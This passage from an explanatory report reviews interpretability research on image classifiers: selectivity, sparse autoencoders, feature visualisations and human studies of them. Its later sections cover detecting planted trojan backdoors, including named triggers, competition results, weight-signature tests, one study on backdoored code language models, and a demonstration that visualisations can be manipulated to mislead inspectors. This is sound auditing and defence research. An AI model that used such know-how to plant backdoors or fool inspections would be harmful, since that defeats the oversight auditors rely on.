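Here μ_max is the unit's average response to the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average across all other classes. A unit that averages 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. The researchers then removed units, measured accuracy, and found that highly selective units were no more important than unselective ones. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed, so ablation revealed a difference that was largely not visible in Guth and Ménard's shared spatial patterns.

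Removing a unit after training shows only what the finished network depends on. Matthew Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed how selective units became during training by adding a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised selectivity. Penalising it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by more than two points. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 lost only about two points of accuracy when its units had almost no selectivity. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in both cases.

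These experiments show the risk of studying only the units that resemble classes, but they are less informative about curve detectors. A curve can belong to a clock, a cup or a wheel, so a curve detector may have a clear meaning even though its class selectivity is very low.

Overall accuracy can hide which photographs a network classifies differently after researchers replace its filters. It can also hide the effect of removing a unit. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found that removing one highly selective unit often barely changed overall accuracy but greatly reduced accuracy for a few classes.

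### Splitting units with sparse autoencoders

Since a feature can be a combination of units, researchers now look for combinations that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder turns the responses in a layer into a longer list of features, of which only a few are active at a time, and then reconstructs the original responses. In the version used in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the two steps are

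z = TopK(W₁(x − b))  and  x̂ = W₂z + b

Here x holds the layer's responses at one position and z holds the features. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to bring x̂ close to x. In the example with the dogs and the car, an autoencoder with three features and k = 1 could learn a separate feature for each, although the layer has only two units.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied an autoencoder to the network's early layers. The ten curve detectors in layer 3b leave gaps in the range of orientations, two of them large. Cammarata and colleagues had partly explained these gaps by pointing to other units that respond to two orientations. Gorton found more curve features that fill gaps, and showed that at least some units researchers had been unable to interpret contribute to such features. The autoencoder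 also separated some polysemantic units into simpler parts. Inspecting units one at a time had therefore missed some curve features, even though curve detectors are the best-studied family in the network.

The 2025 study extended the approach to vision transformers, to which filter surveys hardly apply. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three transformers and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. In a blind comparison, the researchers and 16 people from outside the field both found the features easier to interpret than the original units. Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than those in early or late layers.

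Curve detectors appeared in the transformers too. Another feature responds to an L-shaped corner, but only if the corner fits inside a single image patch. This suggests testing whether the network's answer changes when an image is shifted by a few pixels.

The researchers then connected the features into circuits for individual images. They measured how much of the score for a class remained when they kept only the circuit and set all other features to their usual values:

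faithfulness = (score with circuit − score with nothing) / (full score − score with nothing)

Averaged over circuits of different sizes, faithfulness was 82% to 94% for the three transformers, compared with 27% to 30% for random circuits. The circuits did less well on a second measure. Removing a circuit's features from one layer reduced its features in later layers by only about 54% on average, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. A circuit can therefore account for most of a score while leaving out much of what drives its own later features.

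In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, researchers removed connections from a network until only a circuit for one category remained. The median circuit needed 5% of the connections to keep 85% of the full network's score on a test of how well the circuit does the category unit's job. With about 13% of the connections, the typical circuit scored almost twice as high as the full network. The researchers suspect that competing pathways in the full network interfere with one another. If so, a small circuit can show clearly how the network recognises a category while omitting the interference that causes some of its mistakes.

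### How much the explanations cover

In 2020, Olah said that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units "quite well". These included about 80% of the 1,056 units in the first five layers and a much smaller share of those in later layers. He added that nobody fully understood any non-trivial neural network. The hand-built curve circuit corresponds to about 1% of InceptionV1's parameters.

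The labour varied just as widely. Cammarata and colleagues expected the curve detectors to take a week, but they took months. They say that a glance at synthesised images and photographs gave them the basic idea, and that they used most of the time to check and refine it. The first glance would not have revealed the gaps in orientation or the fragile responses to nearly identical curves, and these details may be what matters to an auditor.

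Sparse autoencoders reduce some of this work. The method in the 2025 study can compute a circuit for an image in a few seconds, but people still have to label the features, and the researchers labelled only 200 per layer, or 6,600 in total.

Knowing what a unit responds to can sometimes help researchers predict errors on new images. Gabriel Goh and colleagues studied CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match images with captions, and found units that respond to written words as well as pictures, including one that responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to the word "spider". This suggested that writing could mislead the network, and when the researchers taped a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod with near certainty. Shah cautions that CLIP may have represented both the apple and the label but had to choose a single class name. In later tests,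 better-worded captions made such errors less common.

The prediction came from observing what excites the units and did not require knowing the shapes of CLIP's filters or the weights between its units. The same approach left some abilities unexplained. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but Goh and colleagues found no unit for the city and no obvious combination of units, such as one for California and one for cities, that would account for it.

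## Experiments on reading and trusting pictures of what units detect

The OpenAI team that studied InceptionV1 used synthesised images as names for its units, then spent months checking what the curve detectors respond to. Few units get that much attention, so an inspector usually has to rely on the picture. People may find the picture unintelligible, or they may read it easily but misunderstand the unit. Experiments in which people predict a unit's responses can reveal either problem, but a low score could result from either one.

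### How a feature visualisation is made

To make a feature visualisation, a program starts from random noise and changes the pixels until a chosen unit responds strongly. The network's weights stay fixed. If x is the image and a(x) is the unit's response, averaged over its feature map, each step computes

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

The gradient ∂a/∂x measures how fast the response rises as each pixel gets brighter, and η sets the step size. This method is called gradient ascent.

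The horizontal difference filter has a response of 0 at a position where the left and right neighbours both have brightness 128. The gradient is −½ for the left pixel and ½ for the right one, so a step with η = 20 changes them to 118 and 138 and raises the response to 10. Further steps darken the left pixel to black and brighten the right one to white, so the picture shows a vertical edge. For a deeper unit, the gradient depends on the current image, so the program has to recompute it at every step.

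Without further restrictions, gradient ascent tends to produce noisy patterns that excite the unit but mean nothing to a person. Adversarial attacks exploit similar patterns. Researchers therefore add regularisation, which steers the result towards images that people can read. For example, the program may shift and rotate the image slightly at random between steps, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. For units with several meanings, it can make nine images together and maximise

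Σᵢ a(xᵢ) + λ · diversity(x₁, …, x₉)

where the diversity term grows as the images become less alike. If λ is too small, a unit that responds to cats and cars may produce nine cats. If it is too large, the images barely excite the unit.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that settings tuned for InceptionV1 did not suit other networks, and that the best λ could differ between two units in the same layer. They ran at least 2,500 steps per batch and searched for the largest λ at which the images still excited the unit as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. Each batch took 2 to 90 minutes on a graphics card.

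A simpler alternative to synthesising images of what a unit detects is to show people the photographs that activate it most. But features rarely appear alone in photographs, so a viewer may be unable to tell a fur detector from a dog detector. Synthesised images are supposed to avoid this problem.

### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared natural images with feature visualizations for units in InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that strongly excite a unit and nine that produce its lowest responses. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and chose the one they thought would excite the unit. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

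In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with photographs, and they were also faster and more confident with photographs. Without any reference images they scored close to chance, so both kinds of picture helped.

A second experiment tested 23 participants, ten of them experts, on 80 different units. They scored 72% with synthesised images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, which surprised the researchers. In the first experiment, participants scored only slightly higher on units that people had picked out as easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference could be due to chance. The neat pictures in publications are therefore probably not much easier to use than the rest. When participants saw one reference image instead of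 nine, and no low-response images for contrast, scores fell to 73% with photographs and about 65% with synthesised images.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how a network handles natural images, and an auditor would agree. Their scores are close to an upper limit because they deliberately made the task easy. They took the exciting test photographs from the top 110 of 50,000 and the others from the bottom 20.

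People can tell a photograph that excites a unit very strongly from one that excites it very weakly without knowing which part of the photograph matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could tell which part matters. They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering about a sixth of the picture. They placed one square where it reduced the unit's response most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more.

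| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthesised images | 68% |
| Photographs, or photographs combined or edited in other ways | 66% to 67% |

Fifty online participants completed the task for each type of reference image. Participants beat chance even without reference images, perhaps because people can guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the sky. Synthesised images added eight points, and photographs did almost as well, although synthesised images were meant to be better at separating a cause from its usual surroundings. An auditor who uses a picture to claim that a unit responds to the ruler, and not to the mole beside it, is making the kind of judgement that participants often got wrong.

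### Newer networks and harder choices

These results concern a network from 2014. Larger networks might be easier to read, since having more units reduces the need for each one to have several meanings. In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the two-photograph task on nine networks, from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They tested about 84 randomly chosen units in each network and recruited more than 1,900 people online. Of over 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed the study's checks for attention and honest effort.

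With photographs as references, participants scored about 80% on every network. None of the networks was easier to read than InceptionV1. Participants scored somewhat lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, though most differences between networks were not statistically significant. A ResNet-50 trained on 400 million captioned images was about as easy to read as one trained on ImageNet, so more training data did not help either.

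Nearly all of the depthwise filters in ConvNeXt's smaller versions have familiar shapes, but its units did not rank as easier to understand than those of InceptionV1, whose regular filters are harder to sort. This suggests that recognisable filters and recognisable units are separate properties, though the comparison is rough because the two networks differ in many other ways and participants never saw any filters.

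Photographs were more helpful than synthesised images in every network where the researchers compared the two. They left out vision transformers because the only method that produced readable images for them added large-scale noise, which amounts to a random search. Synthesised images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were clearly more helpful than those from the ordinary version, but photographs were still much better.

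The most important result for an auditor came from making the task slightly harder. For two ResNet-50 networks, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of the unit's responses. Such a photograph still produces a stronger response than about 99% of ImageNet's training set, though some 12,000 photographs rank higher. Scores dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthesised. People did not reliably read the same units well in both versions of the task.

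The researchers considered whether the harder photographs belonged to a different kind of response, which would make the test unfair. They found that responses declined smoothly, with no separate peak of strong ones. A person can therefore recognise what a unit responds to most and still be unable to predict its response to a more ordinary photograph. Cammarata had reached a similar result for one curve detector using hand-sorted images.

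Testing people is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing them on all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) developed an automatic score that correlates well with the human results. The score could help an auditor choose which units to examine, but it estimates how easy a unit is to read, not whether a particular reading is correct.

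### Pointing at features and describing them

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues reported a flaw in the two-photograph task. Participants can sometimes find the answer by elimination. If the low-response images all show corn and one of the test photographs shows corn, participants can choose the other without knowing what the unit detects.

To measure this effect, the researchers replaced the images that excite a unit with ones from the middle of its activation range, which carry little information. Participants still scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer called ViT-B/32. In the 2023 study, participants had scored 83% for the ResNet and 80% for the transformer. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order, leaving about 27 points for the transformer and 23 for the ResNet. Subtracting the whole baseline may be too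 strict, since knowing what a unit does not respond to is also knowledge. But small differences between networks in the earlier results cannot be trusted.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that had no wrong photograph to eliminate, and applied them to six vision transformers. Two of the models had standard supervised training on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on large, general datasets so that others can adapt them to many tasks. SigLIP learned from captioned images, as CLIP did, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone.

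The preparation went as follows:

1. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's final output, so that people would judge separated features instead of polysemantic units. This gave 3,840 features for the smallest network and 7,680 for each of the others.
2. They chose 559 photographs covering the range of ImageNet classes. For each photograph, they selected the three features that contributed most to the network's prediction.
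3. They explained each feature with a synthesised image, the nine photographs that excite it strongly, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs the feature is active.

In the pointing task, which the paper calls localizability, a participant saw a new photograph and clicked where the feature should be active. Suppose the clicked pixel has a higher value on the feature's heatmap than a share p of all pixels, and that a share m of the pixels lies below the average value. The score is then

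s = 0.5 · p / m, if p < m
s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

If a feature is active in one small area, m might be 0.8. A click at p = 0.95 then scores 0.875, while a click at p = 0.4 scores 0.25. A score of 0.5 marks the average activity, although the researchers describe it as chance level. Random clicks on this heatmap would average 0.35, compared with 0.5 if activity were spread so that m was 0.5. Random clicks therefore score lower on concentrated features, which matters when comparing networks.

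In the second task, which the paper calls semanticity, participants described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used CLIP to score each description's plausibility by comparing it with the parts of the nine photographs where the feature was most active. They also measured how closely different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed. About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers some 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the checks. The table gives the median scores, with the pointing score as a percentage. A description of an unrelated feature would score about 0.19 for plausibility.

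| Network | Training | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

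All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised network of the same size, on pointing, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2's features but worst at locating them, so asking users whether the explanations made sense would have misled a developer.

The size of the gap depends on how the heatmaps are made. When the researchers scored the same clicks against a second type of heatmap, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. ViT-B still came first, and SigLIP remained well behind. The autoencoders are another source of doubt, because only about half of the features for CLIP and DINOv3 reappeared when the researchers trained a second autoencoder from a different random start. Leaving out the features that did not reappear changed no network's pointing score by more than 3.3 points, so the main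 result does not depend on them.

ImageNet may also have favoured the supervised networks. The autoencoders, the test photographs and the choice of important features all relied on it, and features that correspond to labelled classes are probably easier to name. Testing the networks on scans or street scenes would show whether the gap persists.

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties that go with high scores. The best predictor was how concentrated a feature's activity is, measured on a heatmap x with n pixels as

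H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖x‖₂ the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 0 when activity is equal everywhere and 1 when it is all in one pixel. Across the six networks, its correlation with the pointing score was 0.91. Since random clicks earn less on concentrated features, the scoring rule is unlikely to have created this link. Networks that group images into broad categories much as people do also tended to score higher.

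Neither ImageNet accuracy nor performance at dividing scenes into objects correlated significantly with any of the measures. The researchers conclude that interpretability is largely independent of capability, but six networks are too few to establish that. The correlation between plausibility and one of the scene-division tests was −0.77, which would be strong if it held in a larger sample. The data do show that more capable networks are not always easier to read.

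### What carries over to convolutional networks

Both new tasks would work on a convolutional network, because sparse autoencoders and heatmaps do. The scores in the table do not apply to convolutional networks, because all six networks are transformers and Colin and colleagues tested only the networks' final outputs.

For convolutional networks, the best evidence on foundation-style training is still the 2023 comparison of two ResNet-50s, which found little difference between training on captions and training on ImageNet. That study used the older task and single units, so it could have missed a difference. It also found that later layers were easier to read than early ones in the caption-trained networks, so the result for a final layer may not apply to the whole network.

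ConvNeXt V2 would be a useful next test. Researchers could train it with and without the extra pretraining on partly hidden images, then compare the two versions without changing the design. The same experiment could test the link with concentrated activity. Since a filter in ConvNeXt's last stage can span the whole photograph, the features there could be as diffuse as a transformer's.

### Whether the pictures are true of the network

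A feature visualisation can be easy to read and still misrepresent the network. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations misleading with almost no change in its accuracy. They then asked whether visualisations are reliable for networks nobody has tampered with.

They used the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known class. If a picture made for the "cat" unit shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. For each layer, the researchers measured how similar the pattern of activity was between two images, and put the result on a scale:

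score = (S_picture − S_different) / (S_same − S_different)

S_picture compares the synthesised image with photographs of its class. S_same compares photographs within a class, and S_different compares photographs from different classes. A score of 1 means that the network processes the synthesised image like another photograph of its class, and 0 means that it processes the image like a photograph from a different class.

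The scores were close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, because a synthesised cat can have strange colours and textures. But the middle layers contain units for patterns and parts of objects, and a faithful picture of a cat should activate those. The rise in the last third is weak evidence that the picture is faithful, because the program had adjusted the picture to excite the last layer.

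Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. The experiment supports this for units that represent whole classes, which come after many layers. It did not test visualisations of units in early layers, such as the curve detectors, where the processing has fewer steps in which to diverge.

They also asked when a visualisation could be guaranteed to be reliable. Their proof makes the generous assumption that the program finds the images with the highest and lowest possible responses, as well as the values of those responses, f_max and f_min. The question is how well anyone could then predict the response f(x) to a new image. Always guessing the midpoint gives an error of at most

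(f_max − f_min) / 2

For neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error. The argument about shared filter shapes applies here too, because for any such network there is another with the same two images and values that responds very differently to other images. No method can even guarantee to tell correctly whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

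Two very simple units show why. Each sees a left pixel l and a right pixel r, with brightness between 0 and 1:

A = 0.5 − 0.5l + 0.5r
B = 0.9 − 0.9l + 0.1r

Units A and B both give their highest response, 1, when the left pixel is black and the right one white, and their lowest, 0, when the colours are reversed. Their visualisations are therefore identical and make both look like edge detectors. But if both pixels change from black to white together, A stays at 0.5 while B falls from 0.9 to 0.1, because B mostly measures how dark the left pixel is. The weights show this directly, so in this case reading the filter is safer than looking at a picture of what excites it.

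Knowing more about the unit can restore the guarantee. If its response depended on a single number and followed a straight line, the two extremes would determine every response in between. With two or more inputs, as in A and B, the extremes are not enough even if the response changes along a straight line with each input. Knowing a limit on how fast the response can change helps to tell which extreme is nearer, but only if the limit is small.

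The proof concerns the worst case, and trained networks may contain few units that differ so much from their pictures. Participants scored 82% with synthesised images, which shows that the pictures do carry information about photographs. But the proof means that a picture alone cannot be relied on, however clear it looks.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it. They advise regulators and other third parties not to rely on visualisations when auditing a network they did not train. A picture can still suggest what to test, including a possible trojan trigger. If a unit's picture shows whiskers and car fronts, an auditor can collect photographs of cats and cars and measure the unit's responses. The collection should include photographs that excite the unit only moderately, because people were worst at predicting its responses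 to those.

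## Tests on networks with known faults

When an inspection finds no fault in an ordinary network, nobody can tell whether the network is sound or the inspection missed a fault. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a network and check whether an inspector finds it. Most of these experiments use trojans, because they are easy to add and hardly change how the network classifies ordinary photographs.

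An auditor judging an inspection method needs to know both its detection rate (the share of faulty networks it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of sound networks it flags). A method that flags every network has a perfect detection rate but is useless. Some of the best-known experiments include no sound networks, so they cannot measure false alarms.

### Twelve trojans and a thousand readers

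In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) put 12 trojans of three types into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

| Type | Example of a trigger | Output | How often the four triggers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted into the photograph | "Bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
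| Style | The whole photograph redrawn to look like elephant skin | "Ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| Natural feature | A fork somewhere in the scene | "Cicada" | 31% to 43% |

The researchers first tried 16 attribution methods, which produce a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most for an output. They made the task easy by supplying photographs that already contained a patch trigger, then measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's position. For comparison, they used a simple edge detector, which outlines whatever is in the photograph without using the network.

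Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. This method covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the output changes. Five other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average. The heatmaps from the remaining methods were no better a guide to the trigger than the edge detector's outlines. An auditor would be worse off because they would have no photograph of the trigger to start from.

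Casper and colleagues then turned to methods that synthesise images and so need no examples of the trigger. They tested seven existing methods and two of their own:

1. They took the class that a trojan produces, such as "cicada".
2. Each method made 100 images or patches that raised the network's score for that class, and the researchers kept the ten most effective.
3. A hundred people saw the ten images and chose the trigger from eight options. Each method had its own group of 100, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine methods.

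Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best method reached 49%, according to Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, who later reused the test. If a share k of people recognised the trigger and the rest guessed evenly, then

k + (1 − k)/8 = 0.49

which gives k ≈ 0.42. So even with the best method, more than half of the answers were probably guesses. Showing people the images from all nine methods helped slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance.

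How much the methods helped depended heavily on the type of trojan. No method helped people find the style triggers, although three of the four triggers worked at least 96% of the time. These triggers are textures spread over the whole picture, which may be hard to synthesise or hard for people to recognise.

For two of the methods, feature visualisations of individual units were less useful than visualisations of the class output. The researchers doubled the activity of each unit in the last hidden layer, found the ten units that raised the target class output most, and visualised each one. They suggest that several units together detect a trigger, and that many of the ten had little to do with the trojan. The researchers had chosen the units by a causal test and knew which class to examine, so an auditor browsing units without that knowledge would probably do worse.

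Other test conditions also made the 49% easier to reach. The people knew there was a trojan, and the methods started from the right class. An auditor who had to consider all 1,000 ImageNet classes would have 10,000 pictures to look through and no list of eight options. The test also included no clean network, so it gives no false-alarm rate. People shown pictures from a clean network might well have reported triggers there.

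### Four secret triggers

The same ResNet-50 contained four more trojans. The researchers kept the triggers secret for a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants knew which class each trojan produced and that its trigger was a natural feature, and they could use any method to identify the trigger. The table gives their guesses, with the true trigger and the resulting class at the top.

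| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Moore and colleagues | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

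Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right. This is much better evidence than the multiple-choice test, because the entrants had to name an object without a list of options. The triggers were also fairly weak, working only 18% to 40% of the time.

Both of the entries that identified all four triggers compared the network with a clean one. Nicolson used CLIP to turn a word such as "carrot" into a direction v among the activations of the network under test. If g is the gradient of a class score with respect to those activations, the sensitivity of the class to the concept is v · g. Nicolson ranked concepts by

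(v · g in the trojaned network) − (v · g in the clean network)

The subtraction removes ordinary associations, so it should rule out answers like Nguyen's guess of boxing gloves for the punching bag, since any good classifier is likely to connect the two. Yun and colleagues trained an image generator to produce patches that cause the wrong output and looked for differences between the two networks' predictions.

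An auditor can make the same comparison if the supplier started from a public network and the original is still available, but a network that the supplier trained from scratch has no clean counterpart.

Yun and colleagues also beat the previous record of 49% in the multiple-choice test. Across both studies, several methods helped people find the patch and natural-feature triggers, but people still could not find the style triggers.

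### A cue that nobody suspects

Spurious cues raise a different problem, since nobody put them there and the inspector may have no idea what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted such cues in networks that estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis in knees or name breeds of dog. They altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag, adding stripes or blurring the background. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they calculated

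spurious score = P(output is the cue's class with the cue added | output was another class without it)

A network counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They then used a similarity measure, which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones, to compare heatmaps from faulty and sound networks. The table gives results for the hospital tag in the bone-age task and for two ways of making the heatmap.

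| What the researchers compared | Input gradient | Guided Backprop | A useful method would score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged X-ray, and a map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 | High |
| Faulty and sound networks' maps of an untagged X-ray | 0.37 | 0.75 | Low |
| Faulty and sound networks' maps of a tagged X-ray | 0.51 | 0.68 | Low |
| Sound network's map of a tagged X-ray, and a map marking only the tag | 0.56 | 0.61 | Low |

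Guided Backprop marked the tag best when the network relied on it, but it also marked the tag when the network did not. On X-rays without a tag, the method's maps for the faulty and sound networks looked much the same. An inspector could therefore mistake a sound network for a faulty one, or miss the fault after looking only at untagged images.

The input gradient produced rather different maps for untagged X-rays, with a similarity of 0.37, which Adebayo and colleagues treat as weak. But an inspector with only one network has no second map for comparison, and a difference would not by itself indicate a tag. Every heatmap method performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about the blur.

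In a separate experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Some people saw heatmaps, some saw scores from TCAV, which measures a class's sensitivity to a concept that the user names, and others saw the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

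| Explanation | Sound network, not told | Sound network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heatmaps and TCAV made people who didn't know about the cue slightly warier of the faulty network, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3, but did not lead them to reject it. Only people who knew about possible cues and used TCAV gave the faulty network a median rating below 3. With influential training images, the median rating was the same for sound and faulty networks.

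Someone who already suspects a cue, such as a ruler, can test for it more directly by adding rulers to photographs of harmless moles and counting how many answers change. The researchers used this test to establish that their networks were faulty. Explanations would be most valuable for suggesting a cue that nobody had thought of, but they performed worst at this. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way of scoring explanations when the cue is unknown, and argues that some may be effective.

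### A signature in the last layer

Other methods skip human readers altogether and calculate a number from the weights. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, use only the last layer, which turns a list of responses z into a score for each class. Write Wᵢ for the weights of class i. Each training image changes them by

Wᵢ ← Wᵢ + η · (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) · z

where yᵢ is 1 if the image has label i and 0 otherwise, ŷᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i, and η is the step size. In most networks a ReLU comes just before this layer, so no response in z is negative. Only images with label i can then push Wᵢ upwards. The images that teach the network a trojan come from every class but all carry the label of the target class. The target's weights therefore grow in response to the features of every class, and their average should stand out.

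To test for this, the researchers average each class's weights and calculate

Q = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest)

If four classes have averages of −0.02, −0.01, 0 and 0.08, Q is 0.08/0.10, or 0.8. A high Q suggests a trojan that makes the network output the class with the largest average.

Fields and colleagues tried this on 174 trojaned and 502 clean networks of several designs. The trigger in the trojaned networks was either a small coloured polygon or an Instagram-style filter that changed the whole photograph.

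| Trigger | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon, stricter threshold | 95.5% | 1.8% |
| Polygon, looser threshold | 98% | 3.8% |
| Image filter, stricter threshold | 83.7% | 9.0% |
| Image filter, looser threshold | 90.7% | 24.3% |

The lower figures come from the paper's list of thresholds. Its text reports a better result for image filters, 98% detection at 9% false alarms, but this conflicts with that list.

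Even with these good results, the test would produce many false alarms if trojans were rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 networks contain a polygon trojan. At the looser threshold, the test would flag 98 of those 100 networks and 376 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about one in five flagged networks would have a trojan. The test would still be useful for deciding which networks to examine further, since it takes almost no time and needs no images.

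The test failed on a network that estimates people's ages. The trojan raised the average weight of its target class as expected, but that class had started with an unusually low average, so the increase did not make it an outlier. Fields and colleagues also found that an attacker who knows about the test can hide the signature, with some loss of accuracy.

The signature does not appear in every kind of network either. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) looked for it in language models that detect defects in programs and did not find it, even when all the pretrained weights were frozen so that the trojan could only have changed the last layer.

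### Channels that react too strongly

The method that comes closest to inspecting convolutional filters looks for channels that respond too strongly to small changes in the image. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) argues that a small trigger can change the output only if some channels respond to it very strongly. When the researchers added a trigger and measured each channel's response, the channels that changed most tended to have unusually strong weights.

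An auditor who does not have the trigger can still calculate the strength of the weights. The researchers arrange the filters that feed one output channel as a matrix, with a row for each input channel and a column for each position in the filter's grid. They then compute the matrix's spectral norm σ, the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. Within each layer, they remove every channel for which

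σ > mean + u · (standard deviation)

With u = 3, this cut the trigger's average success rate from 98.7% to 2.8% across seven attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 94.0% to 93.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, with u = 5, the trigger's success rate fell from 97.5% to 1.9%. The calculation took under three seconds on an ordinary processor.

Zheng and colleagues set out to remove trojans from networks known to have them, so these figures are little evidence of how well the method diagnoses trojans. A clean network could also have channels above the threshold, and the researchers do not report how often that happens. The best setting of u varies between network designs. It was about 9 for VGG-16, which did not work for other designs, although values between 3 and 4 generally did well.

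### The TrojAI programme

The largest tests of trojan detection come from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026), describes the results. In each round, a test team trained clean and trojaned networks and kept some of them hidden. Research teams submitted detectors, which the US standards institute NIST ran on the hidden networks.

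One team summarised each layer's weights with statistics such as the minimum, maximum, mean and spread, and in some cases the singular values of the weight matrix. It then trained a classifier on these statistics to tell clean networks from trojaned ones. The report gives the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

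Converting AUC into a detection rate requires an assumption. The last column shows the share of trojaned networks a detector would catch at a 5% false alarm rate if the scores of clean and trojaned networks followed bell curves of equal width.

| Task of the networks | AUC | Implied detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection, first two rounds | 0.99 | 95% |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 95% |
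| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 75% |
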